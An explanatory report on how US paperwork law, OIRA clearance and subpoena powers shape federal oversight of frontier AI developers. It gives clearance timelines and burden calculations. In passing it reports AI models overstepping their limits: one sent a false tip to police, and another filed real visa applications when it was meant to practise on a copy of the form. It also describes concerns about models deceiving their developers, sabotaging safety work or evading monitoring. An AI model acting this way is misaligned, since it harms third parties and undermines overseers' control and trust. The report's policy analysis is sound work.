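# How information-collection law affects US government oversight of AI developers

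## What governments ask of AI developers and what a legal demand requires

Information-collection law consists of the US statutes and rules that govern how federal agencies ask people and companies for information. It covers tax forms, census questionnaires, factory surveys and accident reports. Congress wrote nearly all of it before anyone had built a large language model, but it also applies to questions about AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the knowledge about what those models can do and how they behave. The government needs that knowledge to oversee these companies, and it must follow information-collection law when it asks them for it.

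As of December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers as a class to report to the government. The White House declared in October that they must disclose incidents involving their models but named no penalty for failing to do so, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses.

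### What an overseer would want to know

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out one of the fuller lists of what developers should report. Several of them did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, so the list does not reflect only what regulators want.

Kolt and colleagues would have companies describe their current and upcoming training runs, the long computations in which a developer produces a model from data. Companies would report details of each run, including the model's design, the computing power, how the company gathers and filters the data, and what behaviour the training rewards. Hearing about a run beforehand would give regulators time that they have often lacked. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems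 behind products such as ChatGPT.

An overseer would also want test results. Developers run safety evaluations on their models before and after release, and they pay people to attack the models, a practice known as red-teaming. Useful results are often unwelcome, such as evidence that a model can deceive its users, break into computer systems or help with biological weapons.

Governments also worry that models could be stolen. A training run produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, including on who owned and held the weights and what measures protected them (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*).

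Governments also ask about incidents. Kolt and colleagues had in mind deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and near misses. By 2026 another kind had become pressing, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) does something nobody told it to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that breach the limits the operator set. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

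The newest item is what developers do with their own models in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions such as these:

- What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to internally deployed ones?
- Do the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
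- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

One concern is that a misaligned or compromised model doing research inside an AI lab could tamper with safety work, plant flaws in code or poison its successor's training data.

### Why outsiders cannot see most of it

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But outside testing cannot reveal a training run in progress, an unreleased model, a failed safety test or a monitoring log, because these are all on the developer's own computers.

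Even the people an incident affects may not recognise it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Another Anthropic model, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic reported that episode itself, in October.

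The Philadelphia case also shows a limit on what any law could achieve, because Anthropic did not know for about two months what its model had done and could not have reported it during that time. A reporting duty would have shortened only the time between detection and notice, unless it also required the company to keep logs and monitor them.

Outsiders can learn some things about what happens inside AI companies. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that outside researchers have identified incidents they link to OpenAI's agents. Developers also publish a fair amount and sometimes let outsiders examine their systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But Rein needed Anthropic's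 permission, and companies choose when to publish or grant access and on which subjects.

### The agencies and their instruments

Four federal bodies matter most here. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, approves or rejects the questionnaires and reporting duties that other agencies want to impose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and surveys industries important to national defence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can require companies to answer questionnaires for a study without accusing them of anything.

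An agency that wants to bind a whole class of companies normally uses notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, answers the significant ones and then issues a final rule, which has the force of law. A subpoena orders a particular person or company to hand over documents or testify. If the recipient refuses, the agency usually has to ask a court to enforce it.

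An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it affects a private company only where an agency can act on it using existing legal powers. The next President can revoke it. Within the government, an order can take effect very quickly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Within three weeks, a federal document referred to "SI agents" and to a NIST centre called CAISSI, evidently CAISI under a new name.

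### Five things a binding demand needs

To bind a company, a federal demand for information needs statutory authority, procedural clearance, a penalty for not responding, protection for trade secrets, and the ability to withstand a court challenge. It can fail if any one of these is missing.

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can typically issue a regulation only if Congress has passed a statute authorising that kind of regulation. The broadest statutory power that might cover AI is section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute on industry and national defence. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Bullock and colleagues rank the DPA among the most promising of the existing powers, but conclude that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would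 almost certainly need new legislation. A government may have the power to obtain information about a model even if it lacks the power to license the model or block its release.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA), an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must first give public notice and get OIRA's approval, a process known as clearance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Truman's Bureaucrats* (2025) says this normally takes many months. ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a page of the federal government's sourcebook on administrative procedure, lists among the Act's main purposes keeping the burden of paperwork down and getting the most public benefit from the information the government collects. OIRA's approval does not give an agency the power to compel an answer, and a statute that grants that power does not by itself excuse the agency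 from clearance.

A demand with no penalty for refusing is in effect a request. In October 2026, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described incident disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no enforcement mechanism, according to Aydogan's account, which relays reporting by Axios. A week later NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices for handling incidents. All ten are voluntary, including the ninth, "Notify Government." Companies may well comply anyway. Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa applications before the task force's statement came out. A company with more to hide, or less goodwill to protect, would have had little legal reason to do the same.

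The developers' strongest objections concern trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, accept that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, that rivals could learn of a new model well before its release, and that details of safeguards could help an attacker get round them. They propose publishing summaries and passing the sensitive details to regulators through secure channels. Kolt and colleagues similarly propose giving details of training runs only to governments, but sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. They admit that these categories overlap, since a technique for controlling a model's behaviour is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

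US law already gives confidential business information some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose it without authorisation, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts it from public requests. Neither statute fully addresses a problem that Hoefer raises about incident reports. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. This information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher, so companies that fear lawsuits or prosecution will write guarded reports.

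Whether a demand survives in court depends partly on whether it meets the other requirements. A company can argue that the statute does not authorize the questions, that the agency skipped a required step, or that the demand violates a constitutional right. Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act concerns production and gives no power to restrict. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument legally dubious, but nobody had sued when they wrote in July 2024, so no judge had ruled on it.

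### Whether any federal statute obliges frontier developers to report

In a September 2026 Reuters article, Merken and Scarcella found no federal law aimed specifically at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

Some laws written for other purposes can apply to AI developers. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Firms in health care and finance have legal duties when personal data leaks. The FTC can take action against a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. But none of these laws may apply when a developer sees alarming behaviour in a test and no data has leaked and no customer has been injured, which is when early warning would be most valuable.

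The FRONTIER Act, a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would close much of the gap by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and registrations. The summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The bill went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for oversight.

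Even if the bill passed, it would still rely on notice-and-comment rulemaking, with 180 days allowed for each of three sets of rules. Any reporting form that went to ten or more companies would also need clearance from OIRA, unless Congress wrote in an exemption.

### The bottleneck claim and its rivals

One explanation of what limits government oversight, the bottleneck claim, is that general information-collection law, rather than AI law, determines how fast and how much the government can learn about frontier developers. The argument about speed is that clearance takes months, and a model can go out of date sooner than that. As for quantity, the argument is that agencies cut questions, ask fewer companies or settle for voluntary answers to avoid the clearance process.

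If the PRA is the main obstacle to learning about frontier developers, agencies would soon know much more about them if Congress loosened the Act, even without passing an AI statute. If they would not, the main obstacle is something else. General complaints about the Act cannot settle the matter, because a law can be a nuisance across the government without being what stops an agency from questioning a handful of AI companies. The Niskanen Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the PRA perversely undermines its own purposes, but its argument concerns government paperwork as a whole.

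Other observers say the obstacle is a lack of authority. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the administration had no power to make developers submit their models for vetting, though it could use existing tools to arrange a voluntary scheme. According to an August letter on the website of Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the pre-release review that the administration set up is voluntary, and a rigorous process needs a statute.

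Another explanation is political choice. At the end of September, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Republicans and the industry had regarded Biden's use of the DPA to compel disclosure as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei's November proposals for mandatory risk assessments and audits on the grounds that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but smaller companies cannot.

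The last rival explanation is understaffing. Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments would need secure systems, technical skill and legal capacity to use developers' reports, and that these would take significant time and talent to build. On this view, an agency could have a perfect statute and immediate clearance to collect information, and still have too few people able to judge the quality of the answers.

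## How a federal information request is cleared under the Paperwork Reduction Act

*How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick, 2025) traces the present law to the 1930s, when federal officials were already worried about the number of government questionnaires. In 1938 President Roosevelt wrote that he was concerned about how many statistical reports agencies demanded from business. A government board then asked the public for its views and received many angry complaints, especially from small firms. Mechanick, a policy analyst at the Niskanen Center who used to work in OIRA's front office, criticises the Act but defends parts of it.

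The Federal Reports Act of 1942 required agencies to submit their forms to the Bureau of the Budget for approval before asking ten or more people identical questions. Enforcement was patchy. For more than a decade, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare made states file detailed welfare plans without submitting the forms for clearance.

An early version of the bottleneck claim also arose under the 1942 Act. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the FTC and the Federal Power Commission failed to finish investigations of the oil and gas industries, and critics blamed the budget office's review of their questionnaires. Congress removed independent regulators from that review, even though the FTC said the 1942 Act had not significantly slowed its investigations.

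Businesses kept complaining about paperwork, and a commission that Congress set up in 1974 made 770 recommendations, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States. President Carter signed the Paperwork Reduction Act in December 1980. The act created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) and put the independent regulators back under White House review, though a multi-member commission such as the Federal Trade Commission can overrule OIRA by majority vote.

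In 1995 Congress rewrote the Paperwork Reduction Act, adding a 60-day comment period before the existing 30-day one. It also extended the Act to rules that require companies to disclose information to the public or to third parties, which reversed a 1990 Supreme Court decision. A federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies would therefore need clearance, even if the developers never sent a report to any agency.

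### From draft to control number

If the Commerce Department sent the same questionnaire to twelve frontier developers every quarter, the Act would apply because it covers requests sent to more than nine companies. Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents*, sets out the procedure. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, provides the details in a rule, the eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995).

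The department's staff would first write the questions. A department office independent of the people who want the answers would then check whether the survey was necessary, estimate how long companies would need to complete it, and plan how the department would use the results. This review may achieve little. The Government Accountability Office (2005), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at 12 cases and found that the review did not reduce the burden in those cases.

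The department would also write a supporting statement for OIRA. In it, the department would answer 18 questions for an ordinary collection or 23 for a statistical one, according to *Paperwork Reduction Act Efficiencies*, a study for ACUS (Shapiro, 2018). The department has to show that its survey is the least burdensome way to get what it needs and does not duplicate information it could get elsewhere.

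The survey must also have "practical utility", which depends partly on whether the agency can process the answers in a useful and timely way. A department where nobody understands training runs could have trouble showing that it can. Understaffing, one of the rival explanations for weak oversight, can therefore delay clearance as well as the later analysis.

Under the OMB rule, OIRA will refuse some kinds of request unless the agency shows that a statute or another substantial need requires them:

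- reports more often than once a quarter
- written answers in less than 30 days
- trade secrets, unless the agency has procedures to protect them

A quarterly survey is just within the first limit. A monthly survey, or a questionnaire due in ten days, would need a special justification.

Once the draft is ready, the department publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It asks whether the survey is necessary, whether the burden estimate is accurate, and how to improve the questions or make them easier to answer. Anyone can ask for a copy of the questionnaire, so developers could see the questions at least three months before they had to answer. OMB's rule allows OIRA to waive public notice if it would defeat the purpose of a collection or expose trade secrets. But the statute also requires the notices, so it is unclear how far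 OMB could waive them.

The department then considers the comments, revises the survey and submits it to OIRA. It publishes a second notice, which gives the public another 30 days to comment, this time to OIRA.

Ordinarily, a single OIRA desk officer reviews the request, and statistical or privacy specialists may help. If a survey might conflict with the administration's priorities, Mechanick writes, the desk officer would probably alert a political appointee, and OIRA would probably consult the White House policy councils. A compulsory survey of AI companies would be an obvious candidate for this escalation. The White House could use this stage to stop a survey it disliked, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether paperwork law or politics had stopped it.

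OIRA must decide within 60 days of receiving the request or of the second notice's publication, whichever is later. It must allow at least 30 days for comments first. It can approve the survey, reject it or order changes, and it must publish its reasons for any rejection or significant change. If OIRA misses the deadline, the agency may treat the survey as approved and use it for up to a year. But Mechanick notes that OIRA can in practice keep reviewing after the 60 days, because no court will enforce the limit. The deadline matters mainly in negotiations between OIRA and the agency.

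An approved questionnaire receives a control number. The department must put the number on the questionnaire and tell companies that they need not answer a questionnaire without one. Approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the department must ask for public comment again and apply at least 60 days before the approval expires, explaining how it has used the answers so far.

The department also needs OIRA's approval for any substantive change in the meantime, though it can change a form's appearance without approval. If developers began deploying a new kind of AI system a year into the survey, the department would probably need OIRA's approval before adding questions about it.

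### Burden hours and a worked calendar

The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) describes burden as a function of the number of respondents, how often they respond and how long each response takes:

Burden hours per year = respondents × responses per year × hours per response

If twelve developers each spent 80 hours on each response to a quarterly survey, the burden would be 12 × 4 × 80 = 3,840 hours a year. Each company would spend 320 hours, or eight working weeks for one person. OMB reported a total federal paperwork burden of 10.34 billion hours for the 2022 fiscal year, so the survey would add about one hour for every 2.7 million in that total.

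The 80 hours should include reading the instructions, searching for data, training staff, and building any system needed to produce the answers. The department can leave out work that companies would do anyway. If it showed that 30 of the 80 hours went to records that developers normally keep, the official burden would fall to 12 × 4 × 50 = 2,400 hours. Developers probably fear most that a rival or a thief might get their answers. The burden estimate excludes that risk, which OIRA handles separately through the requirement to protect trade secrets.

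The table shows about the fastest the department could lawfully clear this survey. It assumes the questionnaire is finished by 4 January 2027 and the Federal Register takes three business days to publish each notice, the usual time according to Mechanick.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The department sends the first notice to the Federal Register |
| 7 January | The first notice appears |
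| 8 March | The 60-day comment period ends |
| 9 March | The department submits the survey to OIRA and sends off the second notice |
| 12 March | The second notice appears |
| 11 April | The 30-day comment period ends |
| 12 April | OIRA approves the survey, if it decides at the first opportunity |
| 11 May | OIRA's 60-day limit expires |
| 12 May | First answers are due, if OIRA approved on 12 April and companies have 30 days |

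Approval would take 98 days if OIRA decided at once and 127 days if it took all the time it is allowed. Both figures include only one night for the department to read the comments and revise the survey, which is unrealistic.

A typical clearance takes longer, six to nine months from when an agency develops a collection to when OIRA approves it, according to Shapiro. If the department's staff began work on 4 January, they could expect approval between early July and early October, and the first answers about a month later.

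### Where the time goes

The estimate that clearance takes six to nine months has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. It comes from a report Shapiro wrote for ACUS in 2012. For the 2018 study, Shapiro searched OIRA's public database to see how often agencies used shortcuts, interviewed six agency clearance officers and held a group interview with OIRA staff. Shapiro did not time clearances again, and repeated the earlier range without giving a sample size or an average. Mechanick cites page 26 of the 2012 report for an average of nine months, but ACUS cites the same page for a range of six to nine months, so nine months is better treated as the upper end.

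Mechanick also argues that agencies cause much of the delay themselves. Before a request reaches OIRA, it often passes through layers of internal review, which Mechanick thinks often add more time than the public comment periods. The argument is largely about incentives, since an official who insists on clearance for a survey that does not need it is almost certain not to be reprimanded, while one who wrongly skips clearance may get into serious trouble.

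There is some evidence of this kind of caution. In 2016 OIRA told agencies that usability testing, in which staff watch people try out a form or website, generally needs no clearance. Some agencies' paperwork officials kept requiring clearance for years, and in 2024 OIRA issued another memo to correct them.

The time this caution adds is harder to estimate. Mechanick estimates that an agency needs four or five months to get through both comment periods. If the whole process takes nine months, that leaves four or five months for everything else. If it takes six, only one or two are left. The agency spends some of the remaining time writing the questions, which would take time under any law, and may lose some to OIRA reviews that overrun. Mechanick gives no separate figure for the agency's own layers of review.

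Researchers could settle part of the question with OIRA's published data. Its website, reginfo.gov, lists approved collections with the documents agencies submitted, and each submission must include the date of the first public notice. Researchers could use these records to calculate how long agencies take to submit a request to OIRA after the first notice, and how long OIRA then takes. But agencies need not record how long they spent on internal review before the first notice, so the data cannot show all of the delay Mechanick has in mind.

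The site is also difficult to analyse. Marcum (2026), who used to work at OIRA, writes in *reginfo-tools* that it has no public API, badly formed tables and a limit of 1,000 results per search. Tools that Marcum released in September 2026 get round some of these problems. Mechanick's claim about agency caution is plausible, but so far it rests on incentives and examples, and the published totals do not show that caution causes most of the delay.

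A survey of frontier developers would not be a typical case. Most collections receive no comments. From a random sample of collections approved in May 2004, the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 7 percent of first notices received any, and Shapiro found in 2012 that 8.7 percent of active collections had received comments at their last review. AI companies have lawyers and policy staff who would read the notice closely, so the department would probably need more time than usual to answer their comments. But OIRA could move quickly on a survey that the White House wanted.

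### The case for clearance

According to OIRA's *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, clearance limits paperwork, helps ensure that the data are accurate and useful, and protects private information. Pursuing these aims can slow a request, but an agency overseeing AI companies would also want accurate data. If it asked a badly worded question about computing power, for example, it would not be able to compare the companies' answers.

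OIRA reviews requests from the whole government, so it can notice problems that a single agency would miss. Mechanick describes how OIRA found that Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard were collecting much the same information from commercial ships, and worked with Customs to remove the duplication. OIRA also noticed that truck drivers were filing inspection reports even when they had found nothing wrong with their vehicles, and that these made up about 95 percent of the reports. The agency that collected the reports then dropped the requirement to file them when there was no defect, which also gave its staff more time for reports of actual defects. A badly designed system for reporting AI incidents could similarly fill up with trivial reports.

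Some defend even the 60-day notice, the step that reformers most want to cut. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Addressing the ACUS Recommendations on the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2012) argues that the notice is meant to have agencies work with the public on the least burdensome way to get the information. A proposal is harder to change once it is finished and OIRA has received it. This argument is poor for the roughly nine in ten surveys that receive no comments, though it is reasonable for the rest.

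Mechanick wants a faster process but would keep OIRA's review for surveys of AI companies. Mechanick writes that surveying every major AI company in the country "could be an extraordinarily important and burdensome exercise" and that the White House should check such a survey for unnecessary burdens and for consistency with its other policies. Mechanick does not claim that most reviews are this useful. Shapiro estimated that OIRA improves only a few hundred of a few thousand collections a year. A compulsory survey that asks for trade secrets is probably one that OIRA's review would improve.

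The system's direct cost is small. Shapiro put the staff time and publication fees at about $7 million to $10 million a year. Mechanick thinks the greater harm is that agencies never request some information because they expect clearance to take too long. That harm is hard to measure because surveys that agencies abandon during planning do not appear in OIRA's records.

Agencies can avoid some of the delay by getting generic clearance, a single approval that covers a series of similar surveys. OIRA usually reviews each survey in the series within ten working days, with no further public notices. In 2018 the Commerce Department had 14 of these approvals, and it had used them for 844 surveys since 2006. But OIRA reserves generic clearance for voluntary, low-burden and uncontroversial surveys, such as customer feedback forms. It would not cover a compulsory questionnaire for frontier developers,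 which would also be burdensome and controversial.

### Reporting duties in a proposed rule

An agency can also put its questions into a regulation. If the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring frontier developers to report every quarter, it would follow a different procedure, and the Act would add much less delay.

The department would send the proposal to OIRA by the day it published the proposed rule. The public would comment on the reporting duty and the rest of the rule together, so the department would not need a second comment period. OIRA would have 60 days after publication to file its own comments. If OIRA had received proper notice and filed no comments, it could not later reject a reporting duty that the rule specifically contained.

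If OIRA objected, the department would have to respond when it published the final rule. OIRA could still block the reporting duty within 60 days if it found the response unreasonable, or if the department had substantially changed the duty without giving OIRA 60 days to review the new version. Otherwise, OIRA would issue a control number, normally valid for the full three years.

The PRA is unlikely to be the main source of delay for a reporting rule, because most of the PRA's steps happen during the notice-and-comment process that the department has to go through anyway.

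An agency can sometimes issue a rule without first taking public comment, for example when waiting would be contrary to the public interest. Any reporting duty in the rule must still go through the ordinary PRA process, with both notices, unless it separately qualifies for emergency clearance. As Mechanick points out, the legal tests for the two exemptions differ, so an agency could have a rule in force while it waits for permission to use the form that goes with it.

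### Emergency clearance

The head of an agency can ask OIRA to approve a collection without the usual comment periods. The request has to show that the agency needs the information before the normal process would end, and that the information is essential to its mission. It also has to show that the agency cannot reasonably follow the normal process, for at least one of these reasons:

- Public harm is reasonably likely if it does.
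- An unanticipated event has occurred.
- The normal process is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the collection, or to make the agency miss a deadline set by statute or a court.

The agency states how quickly it needs a decision, and OIRA must approve or reject the request within that time. Under the OMB rule, the agency must also have taken all practicable steps to consult other agencies and the public about reducing the burden.

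An AI agent that broke out of a test environment and attacked other computers might well count as an unanticipated event. The department would still have to explain why it needed answers from all twelve developers, and why its mission depended on getting them within weeks. General concern about rapid AI progress would be a weaker basis, because the department could have anticipated that progress. Agencies sometimes stretch the emergency power, but in 2024 the Energy Department dropped an emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after a legal challenge.

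Emergency clearance lasts at most 180 days, counted from the day OIRA receives the request. Congress raised the limit from 90 days in 1996. OMB's rule still listed the 90-day limit in August 2026, but the statute takes precedence.

If OIRA received an emergency request on 4 January 2027, the approval would expire by 3 July. If OIRA approved the survey on 11 January and developers had 30 days to answer, the department would get its first set of answers around 10 February and a second in May. The department would need ordinary clearance to collect a third set in August. If it also began that process on 4 January, it could finish in time on the fastest lawful schedule. If clearance took six to nine months, as Shapiro estimates, approval would come between early July and early October, and the department might have to skip a quarter.

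### What happens without a control number

An agency that skips clearance loses much of its power to punish people who refuse to answer. Section 3512 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, known as the public protection provision, bars any penalty for failing to comply with a collection of information if the form has no valid control number, or if the agency has not told people that they do not have to answer a form without one. The protection applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and a company can raise it as a complete defence at any point in agency or court proceedings.

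A penalty here includes fines, damages, court orders, and the loss of a licence, grant or other benefit. If an agency uses an uncleared form to decide who gets a benefit, it has to let applicants prove in some other reasonable way that they qualify.

ACUS reports, however, that the defence has almost always failed in court. The only successes it identifies are two cases, from 1989 and 1990, in which the government prosecuted people for mining on Forest Service land without filing a plan of operations. The filing requirement had no valid control number.

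One reason the defence fails is that it does not cover duties that Congress itself wrote into a statute. Several people have argued that they did not have to file tax returns because the forms lacked a valid number. Courts rejected this because the tax code imposes the duty to file, whatever is printed on the form.

If Congress passed a law that directly required AI developers to report certain incidents, a missing control number would probably not excuse a company that failed to report. If the law only gave an agency the power to ask questions, the duty to answer would come from the agency's questionnaire, and a developer would have a much better argument than the taxpayers did that a missing number excused its failure to respond.

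The public protection provision makes little difference to a voluntary survey, because companies can refuse to answer anyway, but the agency still needs clearance. According to OIRA's guide, OIRA may insist that an agency stop an uncleared collection, OMB reports violations to Congress and the President, and decisions based on the collected data may be open to legal challenge. An agency that wanted to send twelve developers optional questions would therefore face the same two notices and OIRA review as one that planned to require answers.

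## When the Act applies to a small number of AI companies

A questionnaire sent to twelve frontier developers needs clearance, but the same questionnaire sent to nine might not. Nine companies would be a tiny sample of most industries but could include nearly every frontier developer, so how an agency must count respondents toward the threshold of ten matters more here than usual.

### Counting to ten

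The ten-person threshold applies to identical reporting and record-keeping duties as well as identical questions, under the statutory definition quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

Under OMB's rule in the eCFR, an agency counts everyone to whom it addresses the questions within any twelve-month period. An agency that writes to five developers in January and five others in June has reached ten, but writing to the same five every quarter keeps the count at five. An agency could question nine companies one year and nine more the next, but by then the second group would be describing a newer generation of models.

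The agency must also count any independent entity that a recipient can reasonably be expected to pass the questions to, including separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates. If five parent companies each had to consult one such affiliate, the count would be ten. The agency does not count a recipient's employees or the contractors it hires to help with the answers.

If there were only nine frontier developers and no affiliates to consult, the ten-person threshold alone would let an agency question all of them without clearance. Two further provisions in OMB's rule mostly prevent this. OMB presumes that questions addressed to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involve at least ten persons. It also deems any reporting, record-keeping or disclosure duty in a "rule of general applicability" to involve at least ten. In ordinary legal usage, an agency can rebut a presumption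 with evidence, but not a fact that a rule "deems" true.

The rule does not define "industry", and the answer could depend on the definition. Six frontier developers are a small part of the industry if it includes everyone who sells AI products, but they may be all of it if it includes only companies training the largest models. An agency asking about the risks of frontier models would find it hard to argue against the narrow definition, because it would have chosen the recipients on the basis that they train those models.

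### Four requests to AI companies

Suppose there are twelve frontier developers and the Commerce Department sends a questionnaire to five of them. The department needs no clearance, because five is fewer than ten and is not a majority of the industry. It would need clearance if it sent the same questions to five more developers within a year.

If the industry has only six companies and the department writes to all of them, the presumption applies. The department could try to rebut it by showing that only six companies exist, that none will consult an affiliate, and that no seventh is about to enter the industry. It could add that Congress wrote "ten or more persons" into the Act, while the presumption is OMB's own. This is a reasonable argument, but the rule does not specify what evidence would be enough. A company that did not want to answer would argue that the presumption stands, and if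 it won, the missing control number would protect it from any penalty. A careful agency would at least get OIRA's agreement before writing to the companies. Writing to five companies instead of six would not help much, since five is surely a substantial majority of the industry, but three would not be a majority.

If the department issued a regulation requiring a report from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the department would need clearance even if only three companies had ever trained a model that large. The number of companies wouldn't matter because the requirement would be in a general rule, which would also bind any company that crossed the threshold later. The department would go through most of the clearance steps at the same time as the rulemaking.

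The last request is a negotiated conversation with one laboratory about what it will share before it releases a model, as in CAISI's voluntary agreements. OMB's rule generally excludes a request to a single person, so officials need no clearance. But they could not avoid the Act by asking ten laboratories the same questions aloud, because OMB's list of the forms a collection can take includes interview guides, oral communications and telephone requests.

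The Act also covers voluntary surveys, so making the questions optional would not change any of these results. The FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed generic clearance for voluntary surveys by its economists. The clearance would speed up each later survey, but the agency must go through the full process once to get it.

### Questions written for one company

The word "identical" can matter as much as the number ten. Gilbert Hyatt, an inventor with hundreds of patent applications, argued that applicants could ignore several Patent Office rules because the rules had no control numbers. Those rules govern correspondence between an applicant and an examiner after the applicant files the initial form, which does have a control number. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected Hyatt's argument in 2021 (*Hyatt v. Office of Management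 and Budget*, FindLaw).

The court looked at the questions examiners ask. One examiner had asked an applicant with a new soybean variety about the breeding method, which nobody would ask the inventor of a computer component. Every applicant follows the same procedure for answering, but the court held that this does not make the questions identical. It added that even if some of the rules imposed collections of information, the exclusion for requests to a single person would cover nearly all of them.

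Officials could rely on *Hyatt* to ask one developer how its agent got past a particular control and another how it had tested a particular safeguard, but not to send ten developers the same letter with only the name changed. The court rejected OMB's view that only standardised forms can impose identical requirements, so the substance of the questions determines whether the requirements are identical. However, an agency that asks each company something different will struggle to compare the answers.

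Once OIRA has approved a collection, such as a survey, agency staff need no further approval to ask a company non-standard follow-up questions that clarify its answers. If a developer gave a puzzling figure for computing power, for example, the agency could call and ask about it.

### Comments, testing, intelligence and investigations

An agency can publish a general request for comment in the Federal Register and read the responses, however many companies reply. But it cannot require commenters to provide particular facts about themselves, beyond their identity, before it will fully consider their comments. Developers would probably use such comments to argue about policy, and few would volunteer that they had failed a safety test.

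OMB's rule also generally excludes facts that an agency's own staff observe directly. If government testers ran a developer's model and recorded what it did, this exclusion would probably cover their results. It would not cover a standard questionnaire asking ten developers about tests they had run themselves. The rule excludes public hearings and meetings too, although OMB can decide that a specific item counts as information.

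The Act does not apply to intelligence activities, as Executive Order 12333 defines them, or to federal criminal investigations. An intelligence agency trying to find out whether a foreign government had stolen model weights could therefore question more than nine companies without clearance under the Act, if the questions were part of those activities. The exclusion does not give the agency power to make the companies answer.

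The Act also excludes investigations of specific parties, and the FTC has recently investigated frontier developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and the agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator. By the end of October the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other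 AI companies, and it planned to send demands to more organisations, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

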